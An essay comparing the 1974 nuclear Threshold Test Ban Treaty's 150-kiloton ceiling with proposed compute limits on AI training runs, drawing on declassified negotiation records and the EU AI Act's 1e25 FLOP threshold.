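# Ceiling or Ban: Nuclear Test Yields and AI Training Runs

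## What is the difference between a ceiling and a ban?

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Despite the word "ban" in the treaty's name, smaller tests remained lawful. Campaigners and many governments had pressed since the 1950s for an end to all nuclear testing, but a treaty with that aim did not open for signature until 1996. People who want to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. They can propose a ceiling, which would limit the amount of computation used to make an AI model, or a ban, which would stop the work. Which is stricter in practice depends on where the limit is set and what the parties were doing before they agreed to it.

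### Nuclear tests and the two treaties

A nuclear test is an explosion that weapon designers set off to learn whether a new design works, how much energy it releases, whether an old design still performs, or what the blast and radiation do to equipment. In 1962, the United States exploded a megaton-size device 400 kilometers up and found that it damaged satellites at great distances, according to the US National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. Some tests are also political signals. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after a break of almost three years, the United States responded within two weeks with small underground tests that the Academies describe as essentially a political reaction.

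The energy that a device releases is its yield. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 15 kilotons, so a test at the 1974 limit is roughly ten Hiroshimas. The largest tests were far bigger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), gives 15,000 kilotons for the American Castle Bravo test of March 1954 and about 50,000 for the Soviet Tsar Bomba of October 1961. (The Academies put the Soviet device at 57,000.)

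Explosions of that size in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, and public anger at fallout did much to produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. Its text, in the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It sets no limit on yield, and underground explosions remained lawful unless they left radioactive debris outside the borders of the state that set them off. The treaty has no expiry date, and its preamble states the parties' aim of ending all test explosions "for all time".

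Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It barred both sides from testing weapons underground above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976, so larger tests remained lawful for almost 21 months after the signing. It also committed each side to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", without giving a figure, and to continue negotiating toward an end to all underground tests. The treaty ran for five years and renewed for further five-year periods unless one side gave notice.

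The 1974 treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or reservoirs, until a companion treaty did so in 1976. According to the Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the Ford administration held back the 1974 treaty until then because it "would have been incomplete" without its companion. A state barred from exploding a 300-kiloton weapon could still have exploded a 300-kiloton excavation device.

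According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit while ratification was pending, and the treaty entered into force only on 11 December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on stronger verification. For nearly fifteen years, the ceiling depended on the two governments' separate promises. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two sides also agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a matter for consultation, not a violation.

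### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer runs the model on a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

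Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the distance a car has traveled, and operations per second to the car's speed. A cluster of chips that performs 1e18 operations per second would need 1e7 seconds, or about 116 days, to complete a run of 1e25 FLOP.

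Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amount of data, parameters and compute used, and developers have spent more on training accordingly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the field, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, and that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26.

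The tendency has exceptions, which have become more important. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than models from smaller runs, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, concludes that the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened. Developers now gain capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, or by training it on data that other models generated. Even so, the study treats training compute as the best proxy available before deployment for what a model will be able to do.

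A kiloton measures the energy an explosion releases, while a FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. A 150-kiloton test released the same energy in 1990 as in 1976, but a training run of 1e25 FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did a few years ago because methods have improved.

### Five kinds of rule

Arguments about both technologies often use "ban", "cap", "limit" and "moratorium" as if they were interchangeable. Five terms keep the proposals apart.

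| Rule | What it does | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (cap) | Forbids an activity above a stated size and leaves it lawful below | The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 | Draft treaties that would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP |
| Ban (prohibition) | Forbids an activity at every size, with no planned end | The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 | The European Union's prohibition of social scoring by AI |
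| Pause (moratorium) | Halts an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met | The testing moratorium of 1958 | The six-month halt that an open letter proposed in March 2023 |
| Quota | Limits how many times an activity may take place in a period | A fixed allowance of peaceful explosions, an idea of the early 1960s | A limit on the yearly growth of compute (a near case only) |
| Trigger threshold | Adds duties above a stated size and forbids nothing | On-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons | The European Union's line at 1e25 FLOP |

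The 1958 moratorium was a pause that stopped nuclear test explosions but left the United States and the Soviet Union able to prepare for more. President Eisenhower announced a one-year halt, on condition that the Soviet Union did the same, and later extended it to the end of 1959. After that no formal commitment bound the two countries, yet neither tested until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. It then carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with a greater total yield than all earlier tests combined, according to the National Academies.

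Quotas have played a smaller part. They came up constantly in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, but mostly as quotas on inspections. At the start of the Kennedy administration the United States wanted between 12 and 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union would accept three, and Kennedy eventually came down to seven. American supporters of peaceful nuclear explosions proposed a quota for those, though officials recognized that it contradicted the goal of a complete ban. The 1974 promise to keep weapon tests "to a minimum" is not a quota, since it contains no number. The nearest equivalent for AI is a remark by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". That would limit how fast runs grow from year to year, whereas a true quota would limit the number of runs, for example by allowing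 each developer two a year above a given size.

### Why the European line is not a ceiling

The rule that readers are most likely to mistake for a ceiling is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. In the European Commission's edition, the article presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and it places such models in a class that carries "systemic risk". Erben and colleagues write that developers of these models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the system secure. A developer that does these things may train a model of any size.

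By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that level but could not be sure. A ceiling of 1e25 FLOP would have outlawed all 33 identified models.

The United States had a rule of the same type from October 2023, when President Biden's executive order attached reporting requirements to models trained with more than 1e26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold should work this way, as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, because compute is too rough a measure of danger to be the sole basis for any decision.

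A separate part of the Act bans certain uses of AI, regardless of the model's size. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists practices that have been unlawful since February 2025, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools.

Article 51 also obliges the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. On 27 July 2026 the threshold in the text was still 1e25. A trigger threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and Erben and colleagues recommend one that catches the top 10 to 20. Raising it as training runs grow is therefore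 routine, whereas raising a ceiling in the same way would stop it from restraining anyone.

One agreement can contain both kinds of line. The verification protocol of the 1974 treaty provides for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it also provides for measuring the yield directly from the shock wave in the surrounding rock. A 100-kiloton test was therefore lawful but subject to inspection, while a 200-kiloton test was unlawful even if inspected.

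### Rules that mix the types

Most real proposals combine these elements, and the labels that their supporters choose are not always a good guide.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The proposal was a pause because the halt was temporary, and also a ceiling because it allowed training up to the level of GPT-4. The letter expressly says that it does not call for a pause on AI development in general.

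The weak point of the proposed pause was the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which gives no unit of measurement. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responds to the complaint that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It says that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This fixes the definition, but only OpenAI knew how much computation GPT-4 had used, so a rival laboratory would have had to stay below a limit it didn't know. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate that it labels low-precision.

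American and Soviet negotiators had discussed the reverse combination in 1960. The United States proposed a lasting ban on tests in the air and under water, and on underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on the Richter scale, which seismographs could detect. The Soviet Union also wanted a five-year moratorium on smaller underground tests, and Eisenhower accepted the idea in principle. Together, the two measures would have worked as a complete ban until the moratorium ended. The plan collapsed along with the Paris summit after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

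The 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests of any size in the three environments it names, whether half a kiloton or 50 megatons. It sets no direct limit on the size of underground tests, though its rule about debris restricts size indirectly, since bigger explosions are harder to contain. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), an article in the journal *Security Index*, reports that high-yield underground tests sent radioactive material across borders several times, and that the American and Soviet governments each complained about the other's tests.

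The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Under the definitions above, this is a pause, because a stated condition would end it. But if scientists never reach that consensus, the pause would never end, and it would have the same effect as a ban.

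### Measuring a ceiling against practice

To judge how severe the 150-kiloton ceiling was, we should compare it with the underground tests the United States and the Soviet Union conducted in the years just before they signed. Tsar Bomba, which was more than 300 times larger than the ceiling, is the wrong comparison because the 1963 treaty had already ruled out atmospheric tests and nobody was exploding 50-megaton devices by 1974. The article in *Security Index* counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. The American number comes from media reports and the Soviet one from official data, so the comparison between the two countries is less reliable than the total, but 25 tests in five years is enough to show that the ceiling restricted what the two countries had been doing.

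The same limit can be strict or have little effect, depending on current practice. A ceiling far below current practice is almost a ban for anyone at the front of the field, while one at the edge of current practice allows most of what is already happening and forbids only the next step. The strictness of a ceiling can be judged by looking at what the parties did shortly before they accepted it, counting how many of those activities it would have forbidden, and measuring how far it falls below the largest of them.

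If governments turned the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP into a ceiling today, it would be about one-fiftieth of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, and below the compute used for GPT-4. Leading developers would have to stop training at the scale they have used for years, while most universities and small firms would be unaffected. A ceiling of 1e27 FLOP would be twice the largest known run, so it might not forbid any current training. But developers rarely publish their figures, and one commentator guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that some 2026 models took about 1.3e27 FLOP, which would exceed that ceiling.

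The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, so it would have restricted only the training of stronger models. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run slightly more than doubles in six months, and the pause would have postponed roughly that much growth.

A generous AI ceiling would also become more restrictive over time, because training runs have been growing steeply. Nuclear yields were not climbing in 1974, and the biggest explosions had taken place more than a decade earlier. If training runs keep growing at the rate of recent years, developers would reach a ceiling set at ten times today's largest run in about seventeen months, and the same limit would then get a different result on the test.

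## Why did the 1974 treaty limit test yield instead of prohibiting tests?

The United States first proposed a threshold for underground tests in 1960, with a plan to lower it as scientists learned to detect smaller explosions. The 150-kiloton limit it signed in 1974 had no such plan. Declassified American memos, minutes and transcripts cover most of the steps that led to that limit. Little Soviet evidence is available beyond what Soviet leaders told the Americans and what one Soviet negotiator wrote decades later.

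### The threshold of 1960

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been working in Geneva since 1958 on a treaty to end all tests. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because a small one can look much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. In late 1959 American and Soviet scientists failed to agree on how to tell the two apart, or on how many kilotons a tremor of a given strength represented.

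The American answer was to ban explosions above a certain seismic magnitude, so that the treaty would not need an agreed conversion into kilotons. The British government thought this ingenious, judging by a letter in *Note From Calhoun to Goodpaster*. The American delegation's draft instructions of January 1960, in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960), set the threshold at magnitude 4.75. Above that magnitude, inspectors would visit either 20 percent of the unidentified tremors or 10 percent of all the tremors that the monitoring system located. The drafters expected this to mean 10 to 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union.

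They presented the treaty as a first phase. Joint research, including some nuclear explosions, would improve detection, and the threshold would come down as detection improved. One sentence of the draft referred to "lowering [or eliminating]" the threshold. According to a footnote, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American warheads, wanted "or eliminating" removed.

Eisenhower announced the offer on 11 February, telling reporters that his government had always favored abolishing tests completely, as long as the parties agreed on adequate inspection (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). The Soviet Union officially rejected the offer five days later (*Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference*, 1960). According to an American *Background Paper* from the talks, Soviet negotiators instead wanted an agreement covering every test, with the number of inspections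 settled by political bargaining between the governments.

The Soviet objection makes sense because the testing halt that began in 1958 was still holding in practice. A threshold therefore did not restrict anything the two countries were doing, and the American drafters insisted that the United States would refuse any moratorium on smaller tests and remain free to resume them.

By late March Washington had made a partial concession. The State Department's *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960) proposed that the three governments sign the threshold treaty and at the same time each declare that it would hold no tests below the threshold for an agreed period. The declarations would lapse if the joint research stalled or if another party appeared to be testing. Eisenhower added that his own declaration could not run past 20 January 1961, when a successor would take office. In talks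 with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, he asked for the phrase "a period of time" instead of "a period of years", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion*.

The State Department's *Supplementary Memorandum of Meeting* (1960) gives Macmillan's two reasons for keeping this promise out of the treaty. The two governments had always said they would not sign an agreement without fully effective inspection, and nobody could yet inspect for small tests. A moratorium inside the treaty would also begin only after ratification. The plan therefore combined a verified treaty for tests above the threshold with an unverified promise for tests below it. The plan was abandoned when the Paris summit collapsed in May, and the United States stopped pressing for a threshold after 1961.

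### Lodal's four options

The subject came back in February 1974. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and Nixon's national security adviser, that Moscow was interested in doing something about testing at that summer's summit. Jan Lodal of the National Security Council (NSC) staff then compared the possibilities for Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, ahead of a trip to Moscow in late March. His judgments on the four points that mattered most were roughly these:

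| Option | US security | Verification | China | Senate and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | No new warhead designs, some doubt about old ones, but no change in the ability to retaliate through the 1970s | Unreliable below 5 to 50 kilotons, with little strategic harm from cheating | Moscow unlikely to accept one unless China joined | Strong opposition; Soviet acceptance of inspectors would help greatly |
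| Threshold | Most weapon options protected | Good at magnitude 4.5, though the exact level is hard to police | Beijing likely to see it as pressure | Much milder opposition |
| Quota | Most weapon options protected unless the quota is very low | Poor, because several tests can take place at once | Beijing likely to see it as pressure | Much milder opposition |
| Moratorium | No separate judgment | From a distance only, which could weaken later demands for inspectors | No separate judgment | Only the Senate had pressed for one |

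Lodal thought a full ban would do the United States little military harm. The country would have to give up more efficient warheads and small "clean" weapons, and it would be somewhat less certain that its existing weapons still worked. But an earlier government study had found that its ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack would hardly change. Accuracy mattered more than yield for most weapons, and engineers could improve a missile's guidance without nuclear tests.

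Detection had also improved since the talks of 1958 to 1963. Lodal reported that distant seismographs could identify about 98 percent of tremors as strong as those from an ordinary 5-kiloton test, which left about four doubtful events a year. In theory a country could muffle a test of up to 50 kilotons by exploding it in a cavity or in soft soil, though a test that large was more likely to be discovered by other means. Secret tests below 5 kilotons could succeed, but in his view they would mainly improve battlefield weapons and have little strategic effect. The Soviet Union could not count on hiding the long series of tests that a significantly new design would probably need.

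A threshold raised a different technical problem. A government enforcing a full ban has to establish only that a nuclear explosion took place, but one enforcing a threshold also has to estimate the explosion's size from tremors, whose strength varies with the rock and the path they travel. A magnitude 4.5 tremor might come from a 5-kiloton explosion in hard rock or a 50-kiloton explosion in soft rock. Lodal was confident that the United States could verify a limit set at that magnitude, but he warned that a country could accidentally exceed any such limit and increase tension.

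The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had mentioned a test quota to Kissinger. Lodal thought a simple count could not be verified, since a country could set off several devices together, as the United States itself had done. The two sides could limit the total seismic magnitude of a year's tests, but that would reward whoever tested in soft soil or in cavities. A large quota would also restrict little, while a very small one would come close to a full ban and have the same drawbacks.

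He thought a moratorium useful only if both governments had the will to reach a treaty quickly. Without an end date, it might remove the urgency of reaching one. It would also make it harder for the United States to ask for inspectors later, since each side would be checking the other from outside with its own instruments.

Every option involved China, which was testing nuclear weapons and would not join an agreement soon. Washington had been building a relationship with Beijing since Nixon's visit in 1972. Lodal expected the Chinese to see any further Soviet–American limit as a move against them, and he suspected that Soviet leaders valued a limit at least as much for the damage it would do to Washington's relations with Beijing as for anything else. Soviet officials had also said privately that a full ban must include all the nuclear powers before it took effect, so Moscow could propose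 one with little prospect of being bound by it.

The AEC, the Defense Department's civilian leadership and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed a full ban. They argued that it would weaken the American arsenal, threaten the survival of the AEC's laboratories and allow undetected cheating at low yields. They opposed thresholds and quotas less strongly, because some testing would continue, but they raised similar objections and feared that either would lead to a full ban. Lodal expected Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of Nixon's arms agreements, to campaign against any resulting agreement.

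Lodal's overall advice was to take no initiative. If Kissinger felt he had to propose something for political reasons, Lodal recommended a threshold, which would cause the least trouble with verification, with the agencies and abroad. He thought it would add almost nothing to national security and would not satisfy the people who wanted a full ban. He called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

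### A laughing matter at 140 kilotons

Kissinger discussed the options with his staff on 20 March, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He immediately ruled out a moratorium as heavy-handed Soviet pressure on the Chinese. Lodal told him that a threshold would probably lie between 5 and 50 kilotons and could well affect the multiple warheads planned for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. Kissinger replied that the United States could not accept a threshold that did. Testing those warheads would take about two years. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the State Department's counselor, suggested starting with a high threshold and lowering it later, and meanwhile offering technical talks to "string the Russians along". Kissinger agreed to offer the talks.

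The next day, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered three possible thresholds in a second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. A threshold at magnitude 4.0 would permit explosions of 2 to 20 kilotons, depending on the rock, and one at 4.5 would permit 5 to 50. One at 5.75 would permit about 140 kilotons in hard rock. They wrote that a treaty at 5.75 would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties firmly committed to lowering the threshold, as Japan had proposed at the disarmament conference in Geneva.

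They nevertheless advised Kissinger, if he raised the subject in Moscow, to name either no level or a very high one, such as 5.75, until the agencies had finished a study and come closer to agreement. The agencies disliked the high level least, the Senate would undoubtedly approve it, and most of the peaceful explosions that interested American engineers would fit beneath it. But it would do little to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. India and Israel might even sign such a treaty, the memo suggested, because it would make them look respectable while leaving them free to test.

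Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in the memo that a threshold was attractive because its level could match both what American instruments could verify and the amount of testing that the United States wished to continue. But these aims required different thresholds. Lodal had put the limit of confident verification at magnitude 4.5, which corresponded to a yield well below what the Trident program needed.

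In March 1974, Kissinger and Gromyko agreed in principle to ban tests above a yield they had yet to choose. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kissinger's trip, Sonnenfeldt and a colleague then told the NATO allies that the American side had again pointed out the problems of verifying a full ban and would not join in pressing other countries that were still testing.

### At least 100 kilotons

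Nixon made his formal decision in the first half of June. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies that the president accepted a threshold in principle, if it was at least 100 kilotons and took effect no earlier than 1 January 1976. The United States would accept a limit on yield instead of seismic magnitude if the Soviet Union supplied geological data and kept its weapon tests to named sites. It would oppose a Soviet plan for a quota. Nixon also directed the AEC and the Defense Department to prepare a program to finish all essential testing above 100 kilotons before the treaty took effect.

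According to the summary of their June position paper in DoD and AEC (1974), the two agencies wanted a threshold at magnitude 5.8, an allowance of five larger tests a year for a limited period, and a start no earlier than July 1976. They would accept no moratorium before then. Nixon's memorandum included neither the allowance nor the July date. The treaty set a starting date of 31 March 1976, three months earlier than the agencies wanted.

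The Soviet plan that Nixon rejected would also have limited tests below the ceiling. Tests below roughly 5 to 10 kilotons would be unrestricted, tests above an undefined upper level would be illegal, and a quota would apply in between. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told the NSC later in June that nobody could verify the quota, because a country could fire several shots at once. Fred Iklé, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that including a line at around 5 kilotons in a treaty would create pressure to lower the whole threshold to it.

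At the same meeting Kissinger reviewed the Soviet Union's original proposal, a complete ban with a moratorium while the two sides worked out the details and a right to withdraw if other countries did not join. He called it a maneuver aimed primarily at China, since China and France were sure to continue testing, and added that a full ban also had verification problems. Senator Edward Kennedy had brought a similar proposal back from a visit to Moscow, and Kissinger told Nixon that they had turned it down in about 15 minutes.

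He then listed the advantages of a threshold. It would push Soviet designers toward lower yields, allow a vigorous American test program to continue and keep the weapons laboratories open. Verification would not be a serious problem if the threshold was high enough. The American figure was 150 kilotons "for now".

James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, was less protective of high yields than his department's paper suggested. He argued that, on purely military grounds, a threshold would favor the Soviet Union, which could still develop the smaller warheads in which the United States led. But he saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons, and thought the lower figure might be better. He said that stopping all tests would have severely damaged the American program in the 1950s but would no longer do so. Iklé agreed that a lower limit was preferable and warned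 that other countries would see a high threshold as no limit at all.

Nixon told the meeting, "I never thought that a test ban was any damn good." His case for signing was that Congress would restrain the United States anyway, while nothing at home would restrain the Soviet Union, so an equal limit on both would in practice restrict only the Soviet Union. About two weeks later, back from Moscow, he described the treaty to the American public as another major step toward controlling the arms race, in a speech quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing.

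### Brezhnev accepts the American number

At the Moscow summit, the two leaders settled the main terms in a conversation in the Kremlin's St. Catherine's Hall. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records it almost word for word. Kissinger opened by reporting that the American side had proposed a single threshold of 150 kilotons, and that the treaty probably could not be finished during the visit.

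Brezhnev said that the United States would obviously not accept a complete ban, and that the public would see this as a continuation of the arms race. He dropped the lower threshold and was prepared to accept a ceiling of 150 kilotons, which he called a big concession. In return he asked for two clauses, one committing both sides to keep the number of tests to a minimum, without specific quotas, and the other committing them to find a solution on a complete ban within a set time. He argued that people would then understand that the ceiling was an interim measure.

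Kissinger accepted the minimum and the aim of a complete ban but refused the date. Brezhnev tried again, proposing a deadline four or five years away, but his own prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, then suggested a commitment "without a time limit". Nixon added that a date five years away might delay a ban until then. The argument has some logic, since negotiators often use all the time they have. But Nixon had little reason to fear delay, because he had recently told the NSC that he disliked test bans altogether. The signed treaty followed this exchange closely, with no deadline for a complete ban and no schedule for lowering the limit.

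Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had warned in March that a treaty with a limit at about this level would look ridiculous without a firm commitment to lower the limit. The promise of further talks fell short of such a commitment.

The two sides still had to deal with explosions for peaceful purposes. In another session, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger and Gromyko argued for hours about those above 150 kilotons. Kissinger wanted to halt them until the two countries had agreed on how to observe them. He said that the Senate, where ratification takes two-thirds of the votes, would never accept a treaty that left them unrestricted. Gromyko feared that the Americans would use a halt to stop the Soviet program. Both men treated explosions below the threshold as a much smaller problem. Kissinger explained that the United States did not care whether a peaceful explosion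 of that size was really a weapons test.

A full ban would have had no such line, so any peaceful explosion would have been either illegal or a possible cover for a weapons test. Before Kissinger's March trip, Iklé judged in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that a continuing program of peaceful explosions was almost certainly incompatible with a full ban. Moscow was proposing to end all weapon tests but insisted on keeping its program of peaceful explosions, which Lodal thought was running at about three times the American rate.

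### Why 150?

The declassified papers contain no calculation deriving 150 kilotons from a military requirement or from the limits of detection. Accounts of how the two governments reached the number differ.

The most colorful account comes from Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat on the Soviet delegation. In his diary in March 1984, he recorded what William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, had told him at an embassy reception the day before. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger objected, and he and Gromyko agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was too high, and on his advice Nixon proposed 150 at the summit. Brezhnev, Kosygin and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, withdrew to another room and came back in agreement. Timerbaev heard from the Soviet interpreter that when Gromyko held out for 200, Kosygin told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev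 was not in the room and did not vouch for the story, though he thought it fairly reliable.

Edward Ifft was deputy head of the American delegation that spent about five weeks in Moscow drafting the treaty. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, he recalls that it became clear that the United States would settle on a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, although some in the delegation preferred a higher one. Near the end, the chief negotiator, Ambassador Walter Stoessel, asked each member for a number. Those from the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a lower number, and those from the Defense Department wanted a higher one. The delegates left the choice to the summit.

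Recollections of the talks are not very reliable on details. Ifft says the delegation flew to Moscow a few days before India's nuclear test in May, but the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* dates the talks from early June. Records made at the time are more useful, and they support only part of Hyland's account.

The documents do show the American side proposing 150 kilotons and Brezhnev accepting it. At an NSC meeting in June, shortly before the summit, Kissinger said that a threshold of 500 kilotons would be essentially meaningless, because yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to two. He also reported that the two sides had not agreed on a number and that the American position was already 150, so any agreement with Gromyko on 200 would have to have been made in the few days that remained. The transcript of the conversation in which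 Brezhnev accepted 150 records no protest from Gromyko, who only supplied the word "kilotons" on this point. But Brezhnev mentioned a brief discussion just beforehand, and any quarrel between the Soviet leaders could have happened then.

The figure of 600 is harder to explain. The June paper from the Defense Department and the AEC proposed a threshold of magnitude 5.8. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt equated magnitude 5.75 with about 140 kilotons in hard rock, so the agencies' threshold was close to the final one. Unlike Kissinger, the agencies also wanted five larger tests a year for a while. The 600 may be a memory of the size of those tests, but that is only a guess.

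The Soviet weapons ministries had similar ambitions. Timerbaev remembered that they first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests a year above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Americans would not discuss it. The Soviet diplomats also saw that a sliding scale would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would allow, and that the two governments would struggle to defend a treaty permitting megaton tests.

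There were also practical limits on large tests. Ifft notes that large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, and that the multimegaton US test in Alaska in 1971 had caused a public uproar. The testers therefore gave up little by accepting a limit in the low hundreds of kilotons. The Americans could have accepted a limit below 150. Nixon had ordered the agencies to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons before the treaty started, so the final ceiling was 50 percent higher than the level they were planning for. Schlesinger had seen little difference even at 75 kilotons.

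### How much did verification matter?

Verification was the reason American officials gave most consistently for refusing a full ban, including Eisenhower in 1960 and the American delegation in Moscow in March 1974. The difficulty was real, because about four tremors a year would remain in doubt, small tests could escape notice, and the Soviet Union had never agreed to the number of inspections that Washington wanted. Even if a secret 3-kiloton test changed nothing militarily, a suspicion of cheating that nobody could confirm or dismiss would have given Senate opponents an argument against every later treaty.

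The private papers make it hard to treat this as the deciding reason. Lodal thought the tests the Soviet Union could hide would have little strategic effect. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for Eisenhower's science adviser, had reasoned similarly in 1960 when he objected to a Defense Department demand to inspect every unidentified tremor above magnitude 5. In *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* he argued that a country would need a series of secret tests, not just one, to threaten American security. Deterring such a series did not require catching every violation.

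Verification problems could justify a threshold, but not one as high as the treaty's 150 kilotons. If the United States had permitted only the tests it could not reliably detect, the limit would have been near seismic magnitude 4.5, which corresponds to a yield of 5 to 50 kilotons. The treaty permitted explosions three to thirty times larger, which American instruments could easily detect.

In one respect, a 150-kiloton limit was harder to verify than a full ban. Everyone would notice a large test, but judging whether it measured 140 or 170 kilotons depended on geology and statistics. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that unintended breaches would cause friction and that deliberate ones would be difficult to prove. They also expected the Soviet Union to test right up to the limit while the United States stayed cautiously below it. Ifft describes how American accusations of Soviet cheating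 later troubled the treaty for years, and scientists could not refute them because the same data supported estimates on either side of the limit. A government concerned mainly with certainty about compliance would not obviously have chosen this limit over a ban.

The wish to keep testing explains more, including the floor of 100 kilotons, the delay until 1976 and the instruction to finish the larger tests first. The National Security Archive's *State Department Officials Pointed to Soviet "Technical Violations"* (2013), a collection of documents with commentary, also treats Pentagon resistance as central to the story of a full ban under Nixon. The officials wanted to protect more than military necessity required. Schlesinger conceded that the country could stop testing without severe damage, and Lodal found the same for its ability to retaliate. Kissinger and the AEC both cared about keeping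 the laboratories running and future choices open, which are reasons to continue testing even if every existing weapon works.

The weapons agencies' fear of a slippery slope helps to explain why the threshold stayed where it was, though not why there was one, since they opposed a threshold partly for that reason. In 1960 the AEC had tried to strike out the possibility of eliminating the threshold. The 1974 treaty had no lower line, no quota and no date, each of which would have given campaigners a basis for demanding further limits. Nobody in the NSC minutes states this as the plan, and Kissinger and Nixon had separate objections to each item. Still, the outcome suited the agencies better than the gradual reduction that Sonnenfeldt had suggested in March.

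Concern about China was the strongest argument against the moratorium and the Soviet version of a full ban. Kissinger mentioned it before verification when he explained the refusal to the NSC. It cannot have been the reason for preferring a threshold to a quota, because Lodal expected any of these limits to annoy Beijing. Still, a 150-kiloton ceiling between Washington and Moscow put less pressure on other countries than a ban, which would have exposed China and France as the last governments still testing.

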